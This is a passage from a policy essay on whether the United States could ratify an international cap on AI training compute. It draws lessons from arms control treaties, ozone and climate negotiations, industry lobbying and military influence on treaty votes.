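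That left Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator from Georgia whom colleagues trusted on defence. Nunn offered to support the treaty in return for large increases in military spending. In August 1979 he asked for real growth of at least 4 to 5 percent, compared with the 3 percent Carter had requested. Carter publicly refused to raise the budget that much, partly because it was more than the Pentagon had asked for. He made concessions through the autumn and announced an increase of about 4 percent on 12 December, but Nunn still wasn't satisfied. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter withdrew the treaty from consideration.

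Kreps and colleagues treat SALT II as a treaty that was nearly ratified. They cite the political scientist Dan Caldwell, who concluded that the Senate would have approved it in a vote in the second half of August. Caldwell may be right, but the Senate never voted, so his conclusion can't be tested. It is also hard to see what failed treaty would count against the theory, since any failure can be explained by saying that ratification came to require too many concessions.

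The second pair is a cleaner comparison. The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads within a decade. It had no inspection system of its own and did not require either side to destroy any warheads. John Kerry, a Democratic senator, called it "flimsy" and wanted stronger verification, but Democrats who favoured arms control preferred a weak treaty to none. The Senate rejected an amendment on verification by 50 votes to 45 and then approved the treaty unanimously.

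New START set a lower limit of 1,550 warheads but counted each bomber as one warhead however many it carried, so by some counts it required smaller cuts than SORT. Obama's staff expected ratification to be easy, but they had at least thirty exchanges with Jon Kyl, a Republican senator whom other Republicans had more or less deputised to negotiate. Obama offered $80 billion for modernizing the nuclear arsenal, then added $4.1 billion after the Republicans gained seats in the 2010 elections.

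Kyl withdrew his support anyway. Obama kept the offer open and won the endorsement of another Republican senator, Bob Corker. Former Republican secretaries of state also endorsed the treaty, but about two-thirds of the Republican senators who voted opposed it.

The contrast with SORT fits the theory, but the treaties differed in more than who signed them. New START had a new inspection system for senators to criticize. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, and the parties were further apart than in 2003. Those changes, rather than Obama's reputation, probably account for some of the $85 billion.

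The longer record also suggests that Republican presidents have an easier time getting arms control agreements approved, but the evidence is thin. Kreps and colleagues list 15 major arms control agreements with Moscow since 1945. The Senate eventually approved all nine that Republican presidents signed and four of the six that Democrats signed, a difference that is not statistically significant with so few cases. Republicans also faced delays. The Senate took until 1990 to vote on two testing treaties that Nixon and Gerald Ford had signed in the 1970s.

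An AI treaty would resemble these cases in that most senators can't judge for themselves whether a rival's data centres comply with a cap, so they would look for a colleague who can. But few interest groups pay attention to nuclear arms control. Kreps and colleagues note that trade agreements draw many more lobbyists, who also inform Congress and so reduce the president's advantage in knowledge. A compute cap would threaten the plans of some of the richest companies in the country, and although someone like Nunn could vouch for the treaty's safety, he could not compensate the companies.

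### The test ban defeat of 1999

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear test explosions. The United States signed it on 24 September 1996, under Bill Clinton. On 13 October 1999 the Senate voted 48 in favour and 51 against, 19 votes short of approval. It was the first time the Senate had defeated a security treaty since Versailles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*. Only four Republicans voted for it, and one Democrat, Robert Byrd, voted "present".

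Leaders of both parties had tried to postpone the vote, most likely until 2001, but the USIS Washington File's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999) reports that the compromise collapsed on the day of the vote. The next day, a speaker on an Arms Control Association panel named Kissinger and Brent Scowcroft, a former Republican national security adviser, among those who may have had reservations about the treaty but would much rather have seen it delayed than defeated.

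Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, said the vote was about the substance of the treaty. In *Learning from the 1999 Vote on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kimball (2009), who has campaigned for the treaty, instead mainly blames supporters' political miscalculations, senators who had not studied the issues, and partisan division. The last two fit the ratification model well. Senators who don't understand a treaty need someone they trust to tell them it is safe, and no Republican persuaded enough colleagues of that.

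Substance still mattered to some senators. In the closing debate on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, Joseph Biden, who supported it, said the real issue was whether arms control would survive at all (Congressional Record, *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote*, 1999). If he was right about the opponents, modest concessions would not have won their support.

The timing of the vote may also help explain why the Senate approved New START in 2010 but rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999. In 2010 Democrats controlled the Senate, and Kerry, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, postponed the vote while the White House bargained. In 1999 Republicans controlled it, and Clinton's allies could not get a delay once the process was under way. A president trying to ratify a compute treaty would want 67 votes, but would also benefit from a friendly majority that could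 delay the vote until the president had them.

### Do voters trust hawks more?

The public may also give less weight to what a dove says. In a series of survey experiments reported in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) found that hawks are better placed domestically than doves to initiate peace with an enemy. Mattes and Weeks (2018) described one of these experiments, conducted in April and May 2017 with a representative sample of 1,200 Americans.

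Participants read about an imaginary president in 2027, during a tense rivalry with China in the Arctic. The researchers randomly varied the president's party (Democrat or Republican) and reputation (hawk or dove). Half the participants then read that the president had withdrawn troops and cancelled military exercises, while the other half read that nothing had changed.

Compared with leaving policy unchanged, conciliation raised disapproval by 35 percentage points for a dove and 12 points for a hawk. Mattes and Weeks call the 23-point difference the hawk's advantage.

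Participants who then learned that China had taken advantage of the gesture punished both kinds of president, but the dove more. Those who learned that China had responded with friendship rewarded the hawk but still penalised the dove. Participants were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when it came from a hawk, and they tended to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate.

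Because participants received these descriptions at random, the difference is very unlikely to come from hawks choosing better moments to negotiate, as it might in the historical cases. But the participants were judging a one-sided withdrawal, not a treaty that also bound China, and approval in a survey is very different from a senator's vote. A Pew poll in December 2010 found that 83 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about New START, weeks before the Senate approved it. If an AI treaty got as little attention, the hawk's advantage among voters might hardly matter.

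### When a dove makes the better peacemaker

Voters could remove Nixon from office. Goldfien's 2025 article *To Agree or Not to Agree* argues that where voters can't remove a leader, doves have the advantage over hawks in making peace. To end a rivalry, a leader has to be willing to make peace and able to win support for it at home. Hawks are better at winning support, and doves are more willing to make peace. In a democracy, winning support is often the harder part, which favours a hawk. A dictator has much less need to persuade the public, so a dove can make peace without losing votes.

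Foreign governments should therefore prefer to negotiate with a democratic hawk, who can deliver on a deal, or an autocratic dove, who wants one. Goldfien expects a hawk leading a democracy and a dove leading an autocracy to be an especially promising pair.

Some dictators answer to a party leadership or a group of generals, but a dovish one should have little more trouble convincing them than a hawk would. The hawk's advantage depends on the leader knowing more than the people who can punish the leader, and Goldfien argues that party leaders and generals are usually well informed about foreign affairs.

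The first test is the end of the Cold War. Ronald Reagan had risen in national politics partly by attacking détente, the earlier relaxation of tensions with Moscow. Yet public approval of his Soviet policy surged when he began to engage with Moscow more vigorously, whereas approval of Jimmy Carter's had fallen as Carter sought cooperation. In 1988, the Senate approved the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty by 93 votes to 5.

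Mikhail Gorbachev favoured cooperation before he took power in 1985. He replaced the veteran foreign minister Andrei Gromyko with Eduard Shevardnadze, who was more open to it, and showed little concern about looking soft. Goldfien found no evidence that Reagan worried about Soviet public opinion blocking a deal. But Gorbachev valued Reagan's standing at home, and wrote in 2004 that Reagan's most important quality was that he "had the trust of the American people".

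Egypt and Israel are the second test. Menachem Begin, a hardliner, became Israel's prime minister in 1977 and agreed to return the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured from Egypt. Just before the Israeli parliament voted on the Camp David accords of 1978, 75 percent of Israelis supported them and 78 percent supported the concessions to Egypt. Anwar Sadat had been signalling interest in peace since he came to power in 1970. He kept pursuing peace when several foreign ministers and other senior aides resigned over this, and his police broke up student protests against his trip to Jerusalem.

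Goldfien chose these cases partly because they differ so much. Egypt and Israel share a border and were fighting over territory, unlike the United States and the Soviet Union. Gorbachev answered to other party leaders, while Sadat dominated his regime. The same kind of pairing of leaders succeeded in both cases, so geography or a particular type of dictatorship is less likely to explain the result.

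But both cases are successes with the same pairing, so we can't tell from them how often that pairing fails or how often others work. Goldfien acknowledges that two cases leave much to do and suggests studying every rivalry. Sadat is also hard to call a dove, since he launched a surprise attack on Israel in 1973. The original example, Nixon in China, doesn't quite fit either, because few people would call Mao Zedong a dove. Goldfien's claim is about likelihoods, however, and allows for exceptions.

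People other than voters can also remove a leader. Islamist militants, including army officers, assassinated Sadat in 1981, and Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in 1991. Foreign policy was only one of the reasons in each case, but a dictator considering a concession to a rival would probably remember both.

Goldfien's argument suggests that the United States might have its best chance of ratifying a cap on AI under a president known for toughness towards China, while China's acceptance would depend more on what its leader actually wanted. The argument does not predict that either kind of leader will want a cap, and Goldfien notes that hawks are often unwilling to make peace even when they could win domestic support for it.

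### Ways around the two-thirds vote

The Senate's two-thirds rule covers only what American constitutional law calls a treaty. The United States also makes binding international agreements in other ways, most of which need fewer votes.

A congressional-executive agreement needs a majority in each house of Congress. The United States has usually approved its free trade agreements this way (Congressional Research Service, 2016). Congress can authorise such agreements in advance and set goals for the negotiators. In trade, it frequently offers a fast-track vote if the president meets its requirements (Congressional Research Service, 2023). A fast-track vote can matter a great deal because opponents can otherwise block most bills in the Senate unless 60 senators vote to end debate.

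In the invented negotiation over a compute cap, requiring 51 senators' votes instead of 67 made much stricter caps possible. In practice, a fast-track congressional-executive agreement would come close to this, although the House of Representatives could also block it. Arms control has a partial precedent, since Nixon submitted the SALT I interim agreement to both houses. The House approved it by 329 votes to 7.

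A president can also make a sole executive agreement under the office's own constitutional powers, without a vote in Congress. In the early 1970s, Congress worried that presidents were using executive agreements to bypass the Senate, sometimes without telling legislators. It passed the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, which required the secretary of state to send it the text of these agreements (Congressional Research Service, *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*, 2026).

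A president could promise China a compute cap without a congressional vote on the agreement, but would need a new law or a sufficiently broad existing one to impose the cap on American companies.

The easier routes can also be easier to reverse. A new president can leave a sole executive agreement without anyone else's approval. Reason reports that the Congressional Research Service reached this conclusion about the Paris climate agreement, which the Obama administration had treated as an executive agreement. Donald Trump withdrew the United States, Joe Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025.

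A treaty with 67 Senate votes behind it is not necessarily much safer from withdrawal. The Constitution "is silent as to how treaties may be terminated", according to the Congressional Research Service (quoted in Federation of American Scientists 2017). *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (Mulligan 2018) describes a long dispute between Congress and the executive over who decides. In practice, presidents have withdrawn on their own. Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan without the Senate's approval, and the Supreme Court threw out a legal challenge in 1979. George W. Bush took the United States out of the SALT I missile defence treaty in 2002, thirty years after the Senate had approved it by 88 votes to 2.

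It is less clear whether a president may abandon a congressional-executive agreement without Congress. Even if the president may, any law Congress passed to carry out the agreement would normally remain in force until Congress repealed it. Such a law might protect a compute cap better than the Senate's consent to a treaty would, because American companies would still have to obey the cap after the president left the agreement. However, the president might enforce it half-heartedly.

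At an event described by Brookings, the legal scholar Jean Galbraith pointed out that no president has ever rejoined a treaty approved by two-thirds of the Senate after a predecessor left it. Presidents have, however, rejoined congressional-executive agreements. The United States joined the International Labour Organization through such an agreement in 1934, left in 1977 and later rejoined. If a president withdrew from a Senate-approved AI treaty, a successor who wanted to rejoin might need 67 Senate votes again.

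## When does an industry accept limits on its own products?

Even if a president finds 67 senators willing to trust a rival, companies that expect to lose money under the treaty may turn some of them against it. How much those companies matter depends partly on what the treaty would cost the country and partly on the harm the country would suffer without it. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994), in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*, used these two quantities to classify states in pollution negotiations, measuring the cost of cutting pollution as a share of national income.

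| | Low cost of acting | High cost of acting |
|---|---|---|
| High harm from the pollution | Pusher | Intermediate |
| Low harm from the pollution | Bystander | Dragger |

Pushers demand strict rules and draggers resist them, while bystanders and intermediates fall in between. In the climate talks of the 1990s, the United States tended to act as a dragger, citing scientific uncertainty and the high cost of cutting emissions. A small island state that emits little and could lose land to the sea is close to a pusher.

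States can also move from one category to another. *National Self-interest* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta 2002) describes how West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how badly it had damaged their own forests. Their perception of the harm drove the change. The same could happen with AI if an accident persuaded a government that it had underestimated the danger.

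The typology has a mixed record. It predicted most states' positions on protecting the ozone layer, but on acid rain it explained only the pushers well. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta report that Rowlands used it to predict whether 24 countries would push for, resist or stay passive about limits to slow climate change. Eleven behaved as predicted, compared with about eight expected from random guessing.

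Even in the ozone case, the typology got two countries wrong. It classed West Germany as a dragger and the United States as an intermediate, but both supported large cuts by the end of the negotiations. One reason is that the typology adds up costs for the whole country. In practice, a few companies may bear most of the cost, and sometimes one of them stands to profit from the treaty.

### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

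Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The American company DuPont was the largest producer. In 1985 it held half of the American market and 27 percent of the world market (Smith 1998).

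DuPont at first resisted limits on CFCs. It promised to stop producing them if credible research showed a significant threat to health, but argued that the research so far did not. It also warned that industries connected to CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people.

Some companies that bought CFCs stopped using them before the science was settled. In 1975 the consumer products company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans, and others followed. The United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978, but most European governments did not. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports an estimate that DuPont and other American manufacturers lost 20 percent of the global market as a result. They also ended up with too many factories, and the real price of CFCs did not rise for more than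 a decade.

After that, DuPont insisted that any further controls be international. By the mid-1980s its CFC business brought in about $600 million a year, but this was only 2 percent of the company's sales and had low profit margins.

British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. The following year, officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said publicly that only an immediate 85 percent cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. Joe Steed, the environmental manager of DuPont's CFC division, and the director of the industry's main lobby group both believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. Steed and a DuPont atmospheric scientist also ran their own models, in which continued growth in production significantly depleted the ozone layer in almost every scenario.

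In September 1986, DuPont announced that it supported a global limit on emissions. It argued that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective" and cited trade as one reason. It said alternatives could be sold in volume in roughly five years if companies had the necessary incentives.

DuPont had a good commercial reason to want those incentives. Maxwell and Briscoe report that it expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as the CFCs they replaced. The substitutes were also harder to make, so fewer competitors could sell them. Customers could absorb the increase because the gas was a small part of the cost of their products. If the gas in a $500 refrigerator cost $2, a tenfold increase in its price would raise the cost of the refrigerator to $518, less than 4 percent more.

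DuPont still wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA and environmental groups wanted about ten. The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required industrial countries to halve CFC production by the end of the century and restricted CFC trade with countries that stayed out. DuPont's support had depended on assurances from American officials that the treaty would not give European producers an advantage. According to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005), the French producer Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended.

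The industry had fewer than six major producers, so DuPont's change of position was enough to end their united opposition. But a small number of producers doesn't guarantee such a split. If all of them had expected to lose from a treaty, they could have organised against it just as easily.

### Did DuPont already have a substitute?

The usual explanation of the Montreal Protocol is that DuPont had a substitute for CFCs ready and wanted CFCs banned. European producers suspected this at the time, and newspapers and legal scholars have repeated versions of it since. If it is right, we can learn little from Montreal about industries without a substitute.

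By the late 1970s, DuPont knew of several possible substitutes for CFCs, but its researchers had found each one too toxic or too expensive. It stopped funding the research in the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely and customers had no reason to pay more.

*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) tested whether the industry had made a secret breakthrough. It counted how many American patents and scientific articles each year mentioned the 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. For comparison, it did the same for a group of hazardous air pollutants, which have similar industrial uses but no connection to ozone.

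Few patents mentioned the substitutes before 1987, and the number was not rising. After the treaty it rose by about 400 percent relative to the comparison group. A second method, which compares the substitutes with a mix of molecules weighted to match their earlier trend, gave a rise of about 135 percent. The number of patents climbed gradually, which looks more like new research than the patenting of finished inventions. Dugoua argues that companies with a finished invention would have rushed to patent it as soon as the treaty created a market.

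The gap between 135 and 400 percent shows how much the result depends on the comparison. New rules that Congress passed for the comparison chemicals in 1990 also complicate the comparison, although Dugoua reduces this problem by ending the main patent analysis in 1992. Patents also don't capture unpatented know-how. Still, DuPont's spending is consistent with the result. Smith found that in 1986 and 1987 the company spent less than half as much on substitute research, relative to sales, as it typically spent on research elsewhere. Its spending on substitutes reached the company's average only in 1988, after the treaty was signed.

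Before the Montreal Protocol, DuPont had promising chemicals and good reason to think it could develop them faster than its rivals, but it had no product to replace CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. The treaty made it worth developing one.

DuPont preferred to explain its decision to stop making CFCs by pointing to scientific evidence, which does help explain the timing. In early 1988 several senators asked the company to stop making CFCs, and it replied that severe cutbacks were unwarranted. In March an international panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already thinned by 1.7 to 3 percent. Within a week or so DuPont announced it would end production, though the chairman's letter to the senators gave no date, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*.

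Science can't explain why companies reacted so differently to the same findings. European producers had access to them too, but were slower to accept limits. Scientists also had not yet settled the cause of the ozone hole when governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

DuPont, which sold the most CFCs, may also have feared lawsuits from people with skin cancer. This motive is harder to support, because a plaintiff would have struggled to show that one company's gas had caused their cancer, and Maxwell and Briscoe's detailed account of DuPont's decision does not include lawsuits among the reasons.

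The threat of regulation has more evidence behind it. DuPont researched substitutes for CFCs in the 1970s while the American government was restricting aerosols, stopped when a new administration opposed regulation, and started again when the EPA renewed its pressure. But scientific estimates of ozone loss rose and fell at the same times as the regulatory pressure, so it's hard to separate their effects. In the early 1980s, for example, the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that political pressure, science and profit were all necessary, which is plausible, but one case can't prove it.

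DuPont's bet did not work out as well as the company had hoped. Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some substitutes. Electronics companies began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or redesigned their processes to need no cleaning, which undercut DuPont's most profitable remaining CFC business. Governments also kept tightening the treaty. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and the United States later moved its own deadline to the end of 1995.

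Dugoua sees this tightening as a strength, because each modest but binding step prompted research that made the next one cheaper. But it also means that a company that agrees to one limit may later face a stricter one.

Companies' investments then shaped what governments wanted. DuPont and Atochem expanded production of HCFCs, transitional substitutes that still did some damage to the ozone layer, while Britain's ICI moved faster to chemicals that did none. Falkner reports that by the early 1990s most European governments were campaigning to phase out some HCFCs early, and the United States, which had led the campaign against CFCs, had become more reluctant than they were.

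### Fossil fuels and the Kyoto Protocol

Maxwell and Briscoe warned that climate change would be harder to address than ozone depletion, because the costs of cutting greenhouse gases would fall heavily on particular industries while the benefits would be spread thinly across everyone else. A coal company could not expect to sell the replacement for coal the way DuPont expected to sell the replacement for CFCs.

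American industry fought the Kyoto Protocol before negotiators had finished it. The Global Climate Coalition, whose members included oil, coal and car companies, lobbied against binding cuts. A related advertising campaign in 1997 told Americans that the treaty was "not global" and wouldn't work, because it would exempt developing countries. The complaint, like DuPont's, was about foreign competitors. DuPont got the treaty it wanted, which covered its rivals, but the Kyoto negotiators had already agreed that developing countries would take on no new commitments in that round.

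On 25 July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution that the United States should not sign a climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or one that would bind industrial countries unless developing countries also took on commitments in the same period. Its sponsors were Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska.

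The vote is an unreliable measure of the fossil-fuel industry's power. Senators who wanted a climate treaty also voted for the resolution, and some of them saw it as advice to the negotiators. The resolution was not binding and did not reject any finished treaty text. Labour unions also worried about jobs moving abroad.

Negotiators adopted the protocol that December without commitments for developing countries. The Clinton administration signed it in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. *Three Ways to Understand State Actors in International Negotiations* (Downie 2013) applies Putnam's two-level game to this period, with particular attention to government agencies, which can form coalitions strong enough to block a policy. Agencies as well as companies may therefore have had a veto.

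Some energy companies did break with the rest of the industry. In May 1997 John Browne, the head of BP, said in a speech at Stanford University that the risk of climate change was serious enough to act on. His speech had much less effect than DuPont's announcement. BP was one oil company among many, and coal producers, electricity companies and carmakers all had their own reasons to resist. The United States was also unlikely to pass a carbon law strict enough to make an international limit look like the gentler option.

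### Chemical firms, drug firms and inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and allows inspections of civilian plants that make or use certain chemicals. Hundreds of American firms had to declare their activities, and some had to admit inspectors. Yet the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the trade group that had organised the industry's ozone research, lobbied for ratification.

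The Chemical Weapons Convention did not threaten chemical companies' main business, since few of them had any commercial interest in nerve gas. But American companies stood to lose sales if the United States stayed out, because members had to restrict trade in some chemicals with countries that had not joined. The Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated that the lost exports could reach $600 million a year. Industry representatives had also spent years helping negotiators work out, partly through trial inspections, how to inspect plants without exposing trade secrets.

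The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, three months before it voted on the Byrd-Hagel climate resolution. Industry support made it harder for opponents to present the inspections as an attack on business, but the Clinton administration also had to accept a long list of conditions to satisfy sceptical Republicans.

Drug companies reacted very differently to a similar idea four years later. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and in 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. The American drug industry's trade association opposed routine visits. The microbe that makes a drug and the recipe for growing it may be trade secrets, so a visitor who took a sample could carry away something very valuable. A false accusation of making weapons could also ruin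 a company that sells medicines.

On 25 July 2001 the United States told negotiators in Geneva that it would not support the draft protocol. It cited the risk to confidential business information, but also argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and could expose its research on defending against biological attack. European governments with large drug industries wanted to continue with the protocol, so the industry's worries did not make rejection inevitable, though they probably made it easier.

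The chemical and drug industries both faced inspectors, so inspection alone doesn't explain why only the chemical industry supported its treaty. Chemical companies stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out, and they had helped design the inspections. Drug companies had much less to gain from the protocol and more to lose from a leak. *Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett, 2025), which draws on 21 interviews with negotiators and other experts, reports that arms control has had mixed success in dual-use fields, where the same technology has civilian and military uses. Biology and AI are both dual-use fields.

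### Lobbying and trade across many countries

All four cases rely heavily on American politics, and four cases are too few to show how much lobbying matters in general. *Kyoto Protocol cooperation* (2007), by Fredriksson, Neumayer and Ujhelyi, examined when 170 countries ratified the Kyoto Protocol. Countries with more environmental lobby groups were more likely to ratify, and the effect was stronger where governments were more corrupt. The proposed explanation is that corrupt officials are easier to influence, so lobby groups achieve more with the same effort.

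That finding is about groups that wanted the treaty. The same reasoning suggests that companies opposed to a treaty would also have more influence over corrupt governments, but the Kyoto result doesn't show this directly. Most of the 170 countries had no emissions target under the protocol, so ratifying required little of them. The study is therefore better evidence about joining a treaty that demands little than about accepting one that demands a lot.

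*Environmental Policy, Public Interest and Political Market* found that pressure groups measurably influence how strict environmental policy is in the 22 most developed countries. This bears more directly on what industry can block, but it concerns domestic rules rather than treaties.

In *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* (1994) and later work, the political scientist Etel Solingen argues that leaders whose supporters depend on exports, foreign investment and international lending tend to avoid nuclear weapons, because pursuing them would bring sanctions and frighten investors. Leaders who rely on protected industries, state enterprises and the armed forces have less to lose. Solingen contrasts Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which built their economies on exports and gave up the nuclear option, with North Korea and several Middle Eastern states.

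Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all had some form of American security protection, which could also explain their nuclear restraint. South Korea and Taiwan explored nuclear weapons while their exports were growing fast, and American pressure helped to stop them. This is compatible with Solingen's argument, because the United States could press them hard partly by threatening things their economies needed. But that makes it hard to tell how much of the restraint came from domestic coalitions.

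Bernauer and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their study of 255 environmental treaties, where countries more integrated into the world economy were less cooperative. The two results are compatible because a nuclear weapon earns no export revenue and can lose a country its markets, whereas a pollution limit can make exporters less competitive. An AI limit would be more like a pollution limit, because companies sell AI abroad. Solingen's exporters would have a reason to support it only if staying out meant losing access to customers or chips, as staying out of the chemical weapons treaty threatened chemical exports.

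### Frontier AI compared with earlier industries

The table sets frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, beside the four earlier industries. It simplifies each of them.

| | CFCs, 1987 | Fossil fuels, 1997 | Chemicals, 1997 | Drugs and biotechnology, 2001 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms affected | Fewer than six major producers | Very many | Hundreds | Many | A few developers, many customers |
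| Substitute to sell | Known chemicals, about five years from market | Little that coal or oil firms could sell | Not needed | Not needed | More efficient training methods, unless the treaty restricts those too |
| Foreign competitors | Had gained from a ban in the United States alone | Many exempt from cuts | Would gain if the United States stayed out | Might learn trade secrets | Could overtake if outside the treaty |
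| Stricter domestic law | Looked likely | Looked unlikely | Minor concern | Looked unlikely | Depends on the country |
| Inspection | Production reports | Emissions reports | Declarations and site visits | Visits close to trade secrets | From counting chips to examining code |

The AI industry most obviously resembles the CFC industry in having few leading producers. One frontier developer could end the industry's united opposition to limits, as DuPont did. A developer that thought it was falling behind might welcome a cap that stopped its rivals from outspending it, and the leader might welcome one that kept it ahead. But CFCs were 2 percent of DuPont's sales, and the business was mature and barely profitable. A company that does little besides develop AI would risk its whole future by accepting limits, while a large technology company with other products would risk less.

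Besides affecting developers, a cap that reduced demand would cut sales for chip makers, which already have to follow export rules, and for the companies that build and power data centres. Their combined losses look more like those of the coal, oil and car industries under Kyoto.

Customers may be easier to win over. A limit on training alone would let businesses keep the models they already use, so they would lose only expected improvements. Owners of refrigerators, by contrast, worried about finding refrigerant to service equipment they had already bought. A cap on the compute used to run models would be much more disruptive, because it could raise prices or cut off services that customers have built their products around.

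The hardest problem is finding a substitute for more compute. Nothing does quite the same job, and the nearest alternative is a better training method. If such methods keep cutting the compute needed by two-thirds each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a company under a fixed cap of 10²⁶ FLOP could, after three years, train a model that would have needed 2.7×10²⁷ FLOP at the start. Companies with strong research teams could accept such a cap and might even prefer it, as DuPont preferred a market that rewarded its chemists.

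The substitutes for CFCs worked because they did less damage to the ozone layer, whereas a more efficient training method gives the developer the capability that the cap was supposed to prevent. The research restrictions in the draft by Scher and colleagues would make it harder to get around the cap this way, but they would also remove the incentive most likely to make companies accept it. A government could instead reward products that don't need larger models, such as specialised tools built on existing ones, though it is unclear whether these could ever be worth as much to a developer as the next general model.

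Fear of competitors could lead AI developers to support a treaty or oppose it. If only one country limited its developers, they would probably expect to lose market share abroad, as American CFC makers did after 1978. An agreement that covered every serious rival would remove that objection, and a ban on trade in chips or AI services with outsiders would penalize countries that stayed out. Developers would still need a reason to prefer the agreement to having no limit. DuPont had one because it expected the EPA to impose something stricter. Where no stricter domestic rule looks likely, an AI company risks little by supporting regulation in general while opposing any particular cap.

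The inspection burden depends on how governments write the treaty. Counting chips and measuring a data centre's electricity use would be fairly similar to the production reporting that CFC makers already did. Requiring developers to hand over code and training data, as Scher and colleagues propose for mid-sized runs, would be closer to what drug companies feared. The chemical industry's experience suggests that trial inspections, held with companies before governments agree on a text, could reduce opposition.

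Governments would also need companies' help to work out what was feasible. Falkner points out that the parties to the Montreal Protocol never seriously considered setting up their own programmes to find substitutes, so they had to rely largely on what the chemical industry told them. A government negotiating an AI cap would be in a similar position if only the developers knew how much compute the next generation of models required, and the developers would have a strong incentive to exaggerate the harm a cap would do.

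Companies that have already committed money have more reason to seek delay. AI developers and cloud companies sign contracts for data centres years in advance, and a sudden cap could leave them paying for capacity they couldn't use for training, though they could run existing models on some of it if the treaty allowed it. DuPont wanted to keep using its factories, and the Montreal Protocol gave it more than a decade to halve CFC production. An AI treaty could likewise start with a cap slightly above the largest planned training runs and tighten it on a published schedule. Companies would accept that more easily, but the treaty would restrain almost nobody for the first few years.

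## How do armed forces and weapons establishments affect arms limits?

Generals who oppose a treaty can influence senators more than companies can, because the risk of losing a war is more serious than the risk of losing sales. Most senators also have no way to check whether the generals are right. Since officers know how much a weapon matters to their plans and how easily a rival could hide a violation, their opposition gives wavering legislators a good reason to vote no. If the treaty passes anyway, officers and weapons laboratories still run the programmes it restricts, so they may be able to delay the cuts or carry on in secret.

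*Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996) describes a domestic politics model in which states build nuclear weapons because the programme benefits particular people at home. Most scholars had explained the decision by foreign threats. In Sagan's model, scientists in state laboratories propose a weapon, partly because the work is exciting and brings in money. They find officers whose duties give them a reason to want it. When a foreign danger gives this coalition an opportunity, it wins over politicians by emphasising the threat and playing down the cost.

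Such a coalition is hardest to resist when outsiders can't check its figures. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, Indian prime minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed building a bomb, partly because of estimates that it would cost $42 million to $84 million. Homi Bhabha, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, claimed that India could have 50 bombs for less than $21 million, but his figure left out the reactors and the plants for separating plutonium. Shastri rebuked legislators who quoted it but still agreed to a secret project to prepare for a "peaceful" nuclear explosion.

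In India, the pressure for a nuclear bomb came from scientists in the weapons establishment, and the army was largely uninvolved. Homi Bhabha's successor as head of the atomic energy programme stopped the explosives project, but after he died in 1971, scientists who wanted a bomb lobbied Indira Gandhi, who approved the test that India carried out in May 1974. Nobody asked the armed services how nuclear weapons would affect their war plans, and the defence minister learned of the final decision only ten days before the explosion.

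Sagan concedes that the Indian evidence doesn't prove his domestic politics model, since Indira Gandhi never explained her decision to test a nuclear device. He adds that the model is hard to test because no well-developed theory specifies when pro-bomb coalitions form and win. India also had a possible security motive, having lost a war to China in 1962. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, which compares several countries' nuclear decisions, argues that domestic politics matters but that security concerns shape it.

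### What the Joint Chiefs got for supporting the 1963 test ban

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The heads of the American armed services, known as the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed it before the Senate voted. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* lists the conditions they set:

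- The Soviet Union must not have, or be able to get, an important lead that the United States could not overcome under the treaty.
- Successful cheating must not seriously upset the military balance.
- The United States must be able to withdraw without much delay.
- If the treaty did not fully meet the first two conditions, it must bring enough advantages elsewhere.

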